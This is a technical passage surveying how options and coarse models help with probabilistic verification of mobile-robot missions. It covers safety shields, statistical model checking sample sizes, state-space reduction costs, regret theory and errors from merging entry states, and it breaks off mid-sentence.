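A typical task is to carry out security checks in several offices. The user writes it in a temporal logic for tasks that can be completed in finite time. As in the method of Liu and Fu, a finite automaton tracks how much of the task is done. If some doors are shut, the full task becomes impossible, but the robot should still check the other offices. The planner therefore has three aims, in order of priority:

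1. maximise the probability of completing the whole task
2. complete as much of it as possible
3. minimise the expected time.

Time only decides between policies that do equally well on the first two aims.

The model comes from STRANDS, a research project that put mobile robots in everyday environments for long periods. Robots used it for more than eight months of combined running time. This is strong evidence that the approach is practical, since the planner had to produce new policies while the robots were at work.

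Eight months of operation doesn't by itself show that the probabilities were accurate. A robot can do useful work with a planner that assigns an edge a 99% chance of success when the true figure is 93%. To check the probabilities, a team would have to compare predictions with results, for example by taking the tasks with a predicted success probability of 0.95 and counting how many the robot completed. Measuring the true rate to within two percentage points would take about 450 such tasks.

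Separating the data by time of day makes the estimates more relevant but less precise. A thousand attempts at one edge, spread evenly over 24 hours, leave only about 42 for each hour. Separating the data may still be worthwhile for a door that is busy at nine in the morning and quiet at noon. If failures at an edge are rare, it is probably better to estimate the failure probability from all the data and separate only the durations by time of day.

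### Deadlines and congestion

The 2019 model stores only one expected time for each edge, which is not enough to check a deadline. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2017), in *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, had already addressed deadlines by modelling action durations stochastically and extending PRISM. Their method generates controllers that have a guaranteed probability of finishing a task in time and also pursue optional goals.

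Logged durations are harder to use when robots get in each other's way. Suppose a corridor takes 4 steps to cross when it is clear and 14 when another robot blocks it, which happens in 20% of attempts. The mean is 6 steps, but no crossing takes 6 steps. Keeping the full distribution fixes this for one corridor, but not for two in a row. If both have this distribution, a robot can meet a 10-step deadline only when both are clear. A coarse model that treats them as independent gives this a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the true probability is 0.8 if they are always blocked at the same times.

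Recording the time of day captures predictable congestion, such as a rush at noon, but not congestion that the planner itself causes. If one corridor is usually empty in the logs, a planner may send every robot down it, and the recorded durations no longer apply. Entrance distributions recorded under a random planner have the same weakness, because they also describe the behaviour of a planner no longer in use.

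One remedy is to add each corridor's robot count to the coarse state and measure a separate duration distribution for each count. With ten corridors and up to three robots in each, the counts alone multiply the number of coarse states by up to 4^10, or about a million. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission planning for mobile robots with probabilistic guarantees* lists guarantees for whole fleets of tens of robots as future work.

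## The case for judging safety without a coarse model

Building a coarse model takes a lot of data, and the model's predictions can still be badly wrong, as they were for Delgrange and colleagues in the grid world. Only complete runs of the whole system revealed the error. A team that has to do such runs anyway may reasonably skip the coarse model.

A system could learn a single safety score for each option and steer the robot towards options with high scores. Or it could run the final policy from start to finish many times and count the failures.

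### Learning a safety score for each option

A shield is a program that blocks or discourages dangerous actions while an agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses a logic program to estimate P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of each action by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. It doesn't need the flat model's transition probabilities, but it normally checks safety only one step ahead. For example, a car that accelerates towards a green light is safe at that moment, but may be unable to stop if the light turns red.

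Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the same rule to whole options. They define the safety of option o started in s as

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s_0, a_0) · P(safe | s_1, a_1) · … · P(safe | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ]

where s_0 = s, T is the number of steps the option takes, and E is the average over all the ways the option can run. If every step is safe with probability 0.995, a 4-step option scores 0.980 and a 40-step option scores 0.818. A one-step shield would see 0.995 each time.

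Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given path, each step's safety is independent of the others'. A fogged camera would break this assumption, because if it misses a pedestrian at one step, it will probably miss the same pedestrian at the next. If "unsafe" means entering an unsafe state, the score is one minus the option's probability of ending in X. In the running example, that is 0.98 for "direct" and 0.999 for "detour".

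The score also satisfies a recursion:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s') + (1 − β(s')) · P(safe | s', o) ) ]

Here E averages over the first action a and the next state s'. If the option ends in s', only the first step counts. Otherwise, the safety of the first step is multiplied by the safety of the rest of the option.

We can solve this equation by starting with any guess between 0 and 1 for each state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Ascari and colleagues prove that if the option always ends within N steps, this gives the unique solution after at most N rounds. After k rounds, the initial guess affects the result only through runs that last longer than k steps, and no run lasts longer than N. The two-cell corridor without a time-out has no such limit, but the guess's effect still shrinks quickly, because the probability that the robot is still in the corridor after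 ten steps is below 10^-8.

Calculating the average requires the flat model's transition probabilities. Without them, Ascari and colleagues learn the scores from experience and store them in a safety critic, which can be a table or a neural network. After each observed step from s to s' during option o, they calculate a target

y = P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s') + (1 − β(s')) · current estimate for s' )

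and move the estimate for s towards y. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. An option's score doesn't depend on how the robot chooses among options, so data from any policy over options can train the critic. The training can happen beforehand or while the robot learns its task.

The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its score and rescales the results. In the running example, this has almost no effect. If a policy chooses "direct" and "detour" equally often, the shield changes the shares to 49.5% and 50.5%, and the crash risk per choice falls from 1.05% to 1.04%. The shield makes a large difference only when some options are far more dangerous than others.

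### Results on two city maps

Ascari and colleagues tested their shield in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. An agent drives from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent has four options, one for each direction in which it can drive to the next junction.

The large map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells and simulates inertia by making the agent repeat its previous action, instead of the one it chose, with probability 0.3 at each step. Every method trained for 500,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how much the shield reduced safety violations.

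| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | One-step shield on single actions | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with a fixed penalty for violations | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with an adjustable penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Large | Options without a shield | Almost none left | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with an adjustable penalty | Almost none left | 83% fewer |

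On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the stochastic map, all the methods found nearly optimal routes, so that comparison is fairer. The shield also beat the other methods that use options, so the gain doesn't come from options alone.

These figures measure violations during training, not the finished policy's failure probability. They presumably exclude any violations that occurred while the researchers collected data to pretrain the critic. For a team that starts without such data, 75% is a better guide than 98%.

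### Why a safety score does not verify a mission

Ascari and colleagues support the critic's accuracy with heat maps, which show low scores near the pedestrians and the military zone. They don't give an error bound or compare the scores with exact values. The large map has at most 43 × 43 × 2 = 3,698 combinations of position and school time, so calculating exact scores would have been easy. On the stochastic map, the critic receives the agent's position but not its previous action, even though the agent may be forced to repeat that action. The fixed-point theorem applies to the exact calculation, not to the learned estimates, so it doesn't bound the errors in those estimates.

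Conformal prediction, which uses errors on fresh data to set a margin, could supply a bound. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies it to a learned filter that switches a controller to a safer policy when danger is near. Calibration takes one random state from each of many runs, follows the safer policy from that state and calculates the safety value achieved. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a related method to give a bound that holds for a chosen proportion of steps in the long run, but not at every step.

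Neither method bounds the safety of a whole option. A single run of an option shows only whether that run was safe, so checking a score of 0.999 would take thousands of runs. If the team also recorded where each of those runs ended, it would have the outcome distribution for a coarse model.

Even exact scores would not be enough to verify a mission, because they don't show where an option ends. An option can have a score of 1 and still leave the car in a street from which every other option is dangerous. If every option scored at least 0.999 and a mission used at most 20 of them, the probability of a violation would be at most 0.02, but the scores still wouldn't show whether the car reaches its goal.

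### Testing the whole policy

Running the finished policy from beginning to end avoids these problems. Statistical model checking estimates a probability from a sample of complete runs, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, 2024). The policy can be a neural network. In deep statistical model checking, the simulator queries the network for an action at every step (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023).

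Complete runs also make the analysis simpler. Each option starts where the previous one ended, so the team doesn't have to estimate entrance distributions. To check a deadline, the team counts late arrivals as failures.

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, the team needs 2,995 runs without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05. This number does not depend on how many states or options the system has.

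A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true failure probability is 0.0005, half the permitted value, it completes 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A test that allows some failures needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails with probability below 0.05 takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 306 with ten.

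The team should decide on the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues warn against checking the confidence interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. Stopping this way can give less than the stated confidence, even with a method that is exact for a fixed number of runs.

The runs must also be independent. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each one. This is harder with a real robot. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a shared setup or operator may make the results of different trials similar.

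The result applies only to the conditions tested. GS and colleagues ran one policy 10,000 times at each of several noise levels, in a simulation where it had to reach a goal without exceeding a safety budget. Without noise, it failed in 2.9% of runs, low enough to certify a failure probability below 5%. With random noise of strength 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in its observations, it failed in 38.9% of runs.

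### Testing ten options separately

Suppose a mission consists of ten different options, each used once, and fails if any of them fails. A simple way to show that the mission fails with probability below 0.001 is to show that each option fails with probability below 0.0001. This takes 29,956 runs of each option without a failure, or 52,981 after correcting for running ten tests. If each option takes a tenth as long as the mission, testing the options takes ten times as much running time as testing the whole policy, or almost 18 times with the correction.

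But bounding each option separately wastes data. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, considers a system that works only if both of its components work. The first component passes all six of its tests and the second passes all eight. At 90% confidence, bounding each component separately and multiplying the bounds gives a system reliability of at least 0.417, while using all the tests together gives at least 0.681.

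The same idea works for ten options. Let R be the probability that the mission succeeds, which is the product of the options' success probabilities. If the team runs each option n times, the probability of seeing no failures is R^n. So 2,995 runs of each option without a failure are enough to show that the mission fails with probability below 0.001. If each option takes a tenth as long as the mission, the total running time is the same as for 2,995 complete missions.

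If some of the tests fail, this simple formula does not apply and computing the bound requires an optimisation. Li's algorithm gives a valid bound even if the user stops it early, but the experiments cover only systems with one or two components.

Whole-run testing is therefore the better choice for a single finished policy and a fixed task. It takes no more effort than testing the options, and it doesn't require assuming that each option is as reliable in the mission as it was in its separate tests.

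Neither kind of testing is practical for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence. Dividing each journey into options doesn't help, because each option would need as many runs without a failure as the whole journey.

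### Reusing the runs

The main argument for testing options separately is that the results can be reused across missions. Suppose each of the ten options has completed 2,995 runs without a failure, and that their success probabilities hold from every entry state. Then any mission that uses each option at most once, in any order, fails with probability below 0.001. A team that tests complete missions would need another 2,995 runs for each new mission.

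Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, tried this kind of reuse with a neural driving policy in a simulator. They ran the policy separately on straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, then combined the results to predict its behaviour on seven longer routes. To predict what happens at an intersection that follows a straight road, they gave more weight to intersection runs that started in states typical of a car leaving a straight road.

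With 15 minutes for each method, the separate runs produced on average 14.6 times as many samples as complete runs. Their mean error was 0.029, compared with 0.039 for complete runs. This advantage came partly from running the road segments in parallel. When both methods had the same total computing time, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.038 for separate runs and 0.039 for complete runs. The benefit of the separate runs is that one set can be reused for many routes, while complete runs have to be repeated for each route.

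These errors measure how far each method was from its own result in a larger experiment, so they don't include errors from starting the segments in the wrong states. The larger experiment, with 1,000 complete runs per route and 1,000 runs per segment, does show such errors. Across four properties on each of the seven routes, the two methods differed by more than 0.05 in 8 of the 28 cases, and by 0.116 in the worst one. For the two safety properties on routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was too high, which is the unsafe direction, in nine of ten cases.

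Reusing separate runs is therefore most useful for comparing many routes early in development, when an error of a few percentage points is acceptable. Before relying on a particular route, the team should test it with complete runs.

### Choosing a policy

Whole-run testing evaluates a policy that has already been chosen. Watson et al. (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, note that statistical model checking isn't suitable for models with open choices. Their method combines models of separate scenarios and bounds the probability of an error for any order of the scenarios.

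The number of policies grows quickly with the number of choices. If a robot can choose between two options at each of ten places, it has 1,024 possible routes. To show with complete runs that each route fails with probability below 0.001, the team needs 9,923 runs of each without a failure, after correcting for 1,024 tests, or more than ten million runs in total. Testing the twenty options takes 2,995 runs of each, or 59,900 short runs. If no run fails and the options are equally reliable from every entry state, the team can choose whichever route is fastest.

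A team that trains a policy directly needs only 2,995 fresh runs to test it, but these runs don't show whether a better policy exists. With a coarse model, a model checker can search all policies over options. In the running example, it used six table rows to find the best choice for every deadline up to 31 steps.

A coarse model can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed when a mission fails only after several options have failed. Suppose a robot can leave a building through any of three doors and tries another whenever one is blocked. If each attempt fails with probability below 0.1, whatever happened at the other doors, all three fail with probability below 0.001. Showing this takes 39 runs without a failure at each door, after correcting for three tests, whereas testing the whole mission takes 2,995. But if a caretaker locks all three doors at night, the attempts aren't independent,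 and the coarse model will make the mission look much safer than it is.

A team choosing a policy can use both methods. It can measure the options, use a model checker to find the best policy, and then test that policy with complete runs that were not used to build the model.

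## How much the state space and the horizon shrink

Preparing a coarse model is worthwhile only if it takes much less computation to check than the flat one. The amount of computation depends on the number of states in the model and the numbers of decisions and time steps in a run. Options affect each differently. A robot that crosses five rooms in 100 steps makes 100 decisions in the flat model and five in the coarse one, but the journey still takes 100 time steps. Whether the number of states falls depends on where the options can end.

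### Adding options to the flat model

The simplest way to use options is to add them to the flat model as extra actions. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau et al., 1998) points out that this keeps every state and gives each state more choices, so a round of value iteration takes longer. Replacing the single-step actions with options reduces the number of choices, but value iteration still computes a value for every state.

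They therefore divide the state space into regions, such as rooms. Their options, which they call macro-actions, are policies for a single region and end when the robot leaves it. The robot then makes decisions only in boundary states, the states it can enter directly from another region. The coarse model contains only these states.

In a test on a maze with 121 states and 11 rooms, one round of value iteration took 0.045 seconds on the original model, 0.12 seconds with options added and 0.019 seconds on the model with only boundary states.

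Options can still speed up value iteration overall, even though each round is slower, because one round can carry a value across a whole room. This helps when computing a maximum probability, where the estimate starts at 0 and rises. It doesn't help when computing a minimum expected time from a starting estimate of 0, because the estimate is already too low and extra choices can only lower the minimum. In the maze, where the aim was to minimise cost, adding options to the model made value iteration converge more slowly from a low starting estimate.

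Dividing the model into regions without removing any states also brings only a modest gain. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2025) presents SHARP, a program that solves each block of states separately while holding the values of neighbouring states fixed. It repeats this until the values settle, and splits any block whose values differ widely. SHARP keeps every flat state because it has to return an action for each one. On models with up to a million states, it was at most about twice as fast as PRISM.

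### Where the options end

Suppose a floor of 100 by 100 cells is divided into 25 square rooms, with a doorway one cell wide between each pair of neighbouring rooms. There are 40 doorways, each with one cell on either side, so a robot that always drives from one room to the next makes decisions only in those 80 cells and the cell where it starts.

If we remove the walls but keep the 25 regions, the robot can cross from one region to another anywhere along their shared border. If an option can end in any cell, the state space does not shrink.

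| Where options can end | Coarse states | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Just beyond a doorway | 80 | 125-fold |
| Just beyond an open border | 1,536 | 6.5-fold |
| In any cell | 10,000 | None |

Time-outs can move a model from the first row to the last. Sending every time-out to a single final state avoids this, but it underestimates the robot's reliability if the robot could have carried on.

Dividing the state space into larger regions usually leaves fewer boundary states. With four regions instead of 25, the open floor has 396, but each option then covers 2,500 cells instead of 400 and takes more computation to analyse.

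Options also don't remove variables that still matter when an option ends. With four headings and 100 battery levels, the flat model of this floor has four million states. A robot that has just driven through a doorway faces a known direction, but its battery could be at any level. The coarse model therefore omits heading but keeps battery level, which gives it 8,000 states.

With a second robot, the flat model grows to 16 trillion states. When one robot reaches a doorway and has to choose an option, the other may be at any point in its own option. About 64 billion states have at least one robot at a decision point, and the model also has to record which option the other robot is carrying out. If each robot waits until both have finished, the number falls to 64 million, but the robots lose time at doorways and the result applies only to robots that wait.

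### Checks without a deadline

Options help most when checking reach-avoid probabilities and expected times. Value iteration passes information back one transition per round. If the goal is at least 200 steps away, the estimated probability of reaching it from the start state stays at 0 for the first 199 rounds. With options that last about 20 steps, the estimate begins to rise after about ten rounds.

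Each round of value iteration also takes less computation. A flat model with a million states and ten transitions per state needs ten million multiplications per round. A coarse model with 100 states, four options per state and five outcomes per option needs 2,000. If the options last about 25 steps, the coarse model also needs roughly 25 times fewer rounds, so the total work falls by a factor of more than 100,000.

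Fewer decisions can also limit the damage from badly designed options. Hauskrecht and colleagues consider options designed from guesses of how valuable each exit of a region is. If every guess is within ε of the true value and the discount factor is γ, the resulting policy's value is within 2εγ / (1 − γ) of the best possible one. If every option lasts at least τ steps, the bound becomes

2εγ^τ / (1 − γ^τ).

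With γ = 0.99, the first bound is 198ε, and options of at least 20 steps reduce it to about 9ε. The result applies to discounted values and doesn't directly bound a reach-avoid probability.

Once the policy over options is also fixed, the modeller can remove more states. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) gives a method for Markov chains with rewards and proves that it preserves reachability probabilities and expected rewards. In the running example, if the policy always chooses "direct", absorbing the returns to A into the other outcomes leaves one transition to G with probability 0.978 and one to X with probability 0.022.

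Some questions can be answered before the chain is fully reduced. In one example from the paper, a single path to the target has probability 4/9 and reward 29. The expected reward is therefore at least 4/9 × 29 ≈ 12.9, so a limit of 10 can be rejected without reducing the chain further.

### Checks with a deadline

A deadline check gains much less, because the recursion for V(s, t) computes a value for every number of steps left, even when the robot makes few decisions. The recursion also has to treat each possible duration separately.

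Suppose the deadline is 1,000 steps and each outcome in the coarse model above has 50 possible durations. The two checks then take

flat: 1,000 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^10 multiplications

coarse: 1,000 × 100 × 4 × 5 × 50 = 10^8 multiplications.

The coarse model has 10,000 times fewer states, but the check takes only 100 times less work because each coarse state has 4 × 5 × 50 = 1,000 table entries, while a flat state has ten transitions. Memory also falls by a factor of about 100, from ten million transitions to 100,000 table entries.

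Options whose durations vary widely reduce the gain further. If an option can last anywhere from 1 to 1,000 steps, the coarse check needs about 10^9 multiplications, only ten times fewer than the flat check.

Planning algorithms for learning agents require the same extra computation. In *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2024) explain that the value of a state at a given time step affects every earlier time step at which an option ending there could have started. With single-step actions, it affects only the time step before. Their planner therefore goes through every time step and, for each one, every later time step at which an option might end.

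A coarser time unit reduces the computation. Rounding every duration up to a multiple of ten leaves 100 time units instead of 1,000 and five durations instead of 50, so the check takes only 10^6 multiplications. The result is a safe lower bound on the highest probability of reaching the goal in time, because a robot that follows the policy is never later than in the model. For the probability of a crash before the deadline, rounding down is the safe direction. But the bound may be loose. With durations spread evenly from 1 to 50 steps, rounding up adds an average of 4.5 steps per option, or 180 of the 1,000 steps over 40 options.

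### The cost of preparing the options

The figures so far don't include the computation needed to find each option's outcomes and durations. Hauskrecht and colleagues calculate that solving the equations for one option takes on the order of (e + 1) · n³ operations, where n is the number of states in the region and e the number of exits. They warn that preparing the options can take more computation than solving the original model.

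The step-by-step recursion for the joint distribution often takes less computation. In the million-state example, there are 400 pairs of coarse state and option. If each option passes through 10,000 flat states, with 2.5 transitions from each, following all 400 pairs for 50 steps takes 5 × 10^8 multiplications, five times as many as the coarse deadline check. With this preparation included, the first coarse check takes about 1/17 as many multiplications as the flat one, rather than 1/100.

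The result is worse for the floor with 25 rooms. Suppose each of the four actions can lead to four cells, as in Sutton and colleagues' four rooms, and each room has one option per doorway. The 80 entry cells then give 268 pairs of entry state and option. The table shows the number of multiplications, assuming up to four outcomes per option and 100 durations per outcome on this floor.

| | Million-state model, flat | Million-state model, coarse | 25 rooms, flat | 25 rooms, coarse |
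|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 80 |
| One round without a deadline | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 160,000 | 1,100 |
| Deadline of 1,000 steps | 10^10 | 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| Preparing the options | – | 5 × 10^8 | – | 0.4 × 10^8 |

In the 25-room example, preparing the options and checking one deadline takes about as much work as checking the flat model, even though the coarse model has only 1/125 as many states. The rooms are small, and the many possible durations offset the reduction in states.

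Preparing the options is worthwhile if the team can reuse them. Hauskrecht and colleagues tested this by moving the goal of their maze to 25 random places. When the goal moves, only the options for its room become invalid, so they used a hybrid model that contains every state of that room but only the boundary states of the others. On the floor with 25 rooms, such a model has at most 478 states.

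In the 121-state maze, preparing the options took 24.5 seconds. Each new goal then took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for the full model, so the time saved made up for the preparation after 24 goals. In the mazes with 36 and 66 states, this took 22 and 23 goals. The policies for the largest maze had an average cost about 8% higher than the best possible, because outside the goal's room the robot could use only the prepared options.

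Adding more options can reduce this loss, but the number needed grows very fast. One way to guarantee a good set is to design an option for every combination of plausible exit values. With ten values for each of four exits, a room needs up to 10,000 options. Hauskrecht and colleagues instead used one option per exit and one for staying in the room, which works well in mazes but doesn't guarantee a good set.

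Without a flat model, preparation requires running the options. Showing with 95% confidence that an option fails with probability below 0.001 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. For 400 pairs of coarse state and option, this requires 1.2 million runs, even without correcting for the number of tests. At 25 steps per run and one step per second, a robot would need almost a year of driving to complete them.

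### What learning theory says about when options help

Most theory on the benefits of options concerns how fast an agent learns. It measures regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with always following the best policy.

Fruit and Lazaric compare upper bounds on regret with and without options. Their condition uses the diameter D, which is the expected number of time steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. Let D_O be the diameter when the agent can use only options, S the number of flat states, T_max the longest possible duration and τ_min the shortest mean duration of any option. In the long run, the bound is lower with options if

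D_O · √S + T_max ≤ D · √(S · τ_min).

This assumes that the options still allow the best policy, that there are no more options than single-step actions, and that every option has a maximum duration. For example, if the options double the diameter, a mean duration of at least nine steps is enough, as long as T_max is at most D · √S.

Fruit and Lazaric show that options can speed up learning without removing any states. Their example is an open grid of d by d cells with options that move up to m steps in one direction and are equally likely to stop after each number of steps. Every cell is still a coarse state. As learning continues, the ratio of the two regret bounds approaches roughly

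(1 + 2m²/d) · √(2/(m + 1)).

With d = 400 and m = 8, this is about 0.62, so the bound is 38% lower with options. With m = 40, it is about 2, and the options make the bound worse. In their experiments on smaller grids, regret also fell and then rose as the options got longer.

If the options always move exactly m steps, no value of m meets the condition above, so the theory no longer guarantees a benefit. When m is above 1, the agent may need a random restart to reach the next cell, and the diameter can be up to 1 + m² times as large. Options with no maximum duration have a worse regret bound in the long run than single-step actions, though Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness or an artifact of their proof.

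The diameter measures how hard it is for an agent to explore. It has no direct role in model checking, because a model checker already has the probabilities and doesn't need to explore to find them. In the open grid, options may help an agent learn, but they don't reduce the number of states a model checker has to handle.

One part of the bound does carry over. If the options exclude the best policy, the agent loses reward at every step, however long it learns. Similarly, the highest probability computed on a coarse model can be lower than the true maximum, and more computation won't reduce the difference.

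*Regret Minimization in MDPs with Options without Prior Knowledge* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2017) removes the need to know in advance how widely each option's durations and rewards vary. Its agent estimates the single-step transitions inside each option and calculates the option's behaviour from them. When two options take the same action in the same state, the agent uses the data from either one to estimate both. A team preparing a coarse model can estimate its options from logs in the same way, which may greatly reduce the year of driving if the options overlap.

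In exchange, the regret bound has an extra term, which tends to be larger for options that last long or pass through many states. In a four-room maze of 14 by 14 cells, the better version of the new method had almost half the regret of an agent that used only single-step actions. The older method, which was given information about the options in advance, did worse than that agent. The new method and the single-step agent had similar running times in these experiments, so the new method did not save computation.

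Their analysis also favours options that can end in only a few states, because the agent then has fewer probabilities to estimate. Model checking takes less computation with such options, since the work is proportional to the number of outcomes per option.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the main quantity is d, the average number of options the agent chooses per attempt. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-MDP*, bound this number. With H steps per attempt, options that last between τ_min and τ_max steps, and a shortest mean duration of μ, the number is below

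H/μ + √(32 · (τ_max − τ_min) · H · ln(2/δ) / μ³)

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 steps and options that last between 1 and 50 steps, with a mean of 25, this gives fewer than 60 choices with 95% confidence. The first term alone gives 40.

The 2024 paper by the same researchers has a tighter regret bound, proportional to H · √(S · O · K · d), where O is the number of options and K the number of attempts. For single-step actions, the corresponding bound replaces O with the number of actions, A, and d with H. If O equals A and the agent makes 40 choices (d) in 1,000 steps (H), options reduce the number of decisions by a factor of 25 but the bound only by a factor of five, because the bound depends on the square root of the number of decisions.

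These figures assume that the options already exist. If the agent also has to learn them, the 2024 analysis favours options when

C_L · √(O · d / (A · H)) + C_H · √(O · α³) < 1,

where α is the longest option's share of the H steps. The constants C_L and C_H measure how differently the agent and the best policy distribute their visits over the states. With four options, four actions and α = 0.05, the left side is about 0.22 if both constants are 1, but it exceeds 1 if both are 5. The analysis also assumes that the best policy for each option is part of a best policy for the whole task, much like the condition that Junges and Spaan place on their blocks.

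With a smaller d, model checking takes fewer rounds when there is no deadline, and each run has fewer options whose estimates could be wrong. A deadline check still has to go through all 1,000 steps.

### The sizes tested so far

Systems with learned options have been small enough to check without the options, at least when we can count their states. The very large systems come from work that starts with a known model.

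| Work | Largest countable test system | Flat states |
|---|---|---|
| Hauskrecht and colleagues | Maze with 11 rooms | 121 |
| Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues | Open grid | 400 |
| Neary and colleagues | Labyrinth | 1,600 |
| Ascari and colleagues | City map | 3,698 |
| Evangelidis and colleagues | Models divided into blocks, without options | About 10^6 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Grid of 62,500 rooms | 6.6 × 10^8 |
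| Junges and Spaan | Networks, schedulers and robots | About 10^9 |

The table omits the grid worlds and Doom levels of Delgrange and colleagues because the moving adversaries in them make the states impractical to count. These environments are probably the hardest test of learned options so far.

The largest models consist mostly of repeated parts, such as a few kinds of room. An office building or hospital has far fewer rooms, but their furniture, doors and traffic differ, so a team would have to analyse or measure many of them separately. These experiments therefore show that a model checker can handle a very large number of similar parts, which is a different problem from handling 200 different rooms.

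A single robot may not need a coarse model. The floor with headings and battery levels has four million flat states, and Storm checked a flat model with 21 million in 258 seconds. The case for a coarse model is stronger with two robots, whose 16 trillion states are thousands of times more than in any system in the table. Evangelidis and colleagues cite recent benchmarks in which both PRISM and Storm still run out of time on large models.

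The service robots of Lacerda and colleagues are the best example of real use. Their planner started from a map of places, so there was no flat model of the building to shrink. For a team in this position, the main saving is not having to build one.

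## Whether an option's outcome depends on more than the coarse state

A coarse model can safely leave out states the robot only passes through. Many teams also merge several entry states into one coarse state, such as "in the doorway" for every position and heading in it. The theorem of Sutton and colleagues that an MDP with options forms an SMDP doesn't cover this merging, because it assumes that the model contains the exact flat state whenever the robot chooses an option.

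If an option works better from some of the merged states than from others, its outcome depends on where in the coarse state the robot starts, and therefore on which option brought it there. The coarse process is then not semi-Markov.

### Two doors into one room

Suppose a robot has to reach a lift in room R. The option "go to the lift" succeeds with probability 0.99 from the west door and 0.80 from the east door, where a row of chairs is in the way. The robot gets through the west corridor with probability 0.95 and the east corridor with probability 0.98. If the coarse model has a single state for R and half the test runs started at each door, the option's success probability in the model is 0.895.

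This number is wrong for both routes. The table shows what a model checker would compute for each route if the team used the average, used the worst case, or gave each door its own coarse state.

| Treatment of R | West route | East route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0.895) | 0.850 | 0.877 | East |
| Worst case (0.80) | 0.760 | 0.784 | East |
| One state for each door | 0.941 | 0.784 | West |

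The last row is correct. With the average, the model checker picks the worse route and reports that this route meets a requirement of 0.85, although the robot's actual probability of success is only 0.78.

More test runs only make the estimate of 0.895 more precise. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose single actions but observe only coarse states. An agent's estimates approach an average over the flat states, weighted by how often it acted in each one while collecting data, so a new policy changes the weights.

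Samples from a merged state can also depend on each other. In an example from the paper, coarse state A contains flat states 1 and 2. The system moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, and otherwise moves to C. B always leads back to 1, and C to 2. If the system starts in 1, its first two departures from A both lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second departure leads to B with overall probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so if the two were independent, the probability that both lead to B would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312.

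Many standard error bounds assume independent samples. Starre and colleagues prove a bound that allows dependence between samples and needs roughly four times as many of them. But it only limits the estimate's distance from the weighted average of the routes, so a team could be very confident of 0.895 even though that figure is wrong for both routes.

### Taking the worst case over entry states

Giving each door its own state works when there are two doors. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2020) describes a robot that can't reverse. If it enters a doorway facing the next room, it can drive straight on, but getting there is much harder if it faces the other way. Heading is continuous, so a separate coarse state for each heading would give the model infinitely many states.

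Their robust algorithm, R-AVI, keeps one state per region and computes a range. For region R, option o and next region R', the lower number is

T_inf(R, o, R') = the lowest value of Σ γ^k P(R', k | s, o) over all flat states s in R.

T_sup is the highest value. The algorithm treats rewards the same way. Value iteration with the lower numbers gives a value the robot achieves from any state in the region, and with the higher numbers it gives an upper limit. R-AVI picks the policy over options that has the best lower value.

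Let ε_T be the largest gap between T_sup and T_inf, ε_R the largest gap in rewards and N the number of regions. If N·ε_T is below 1 − γ, the chosen policy's value falls short of the best policy over the same options by at most

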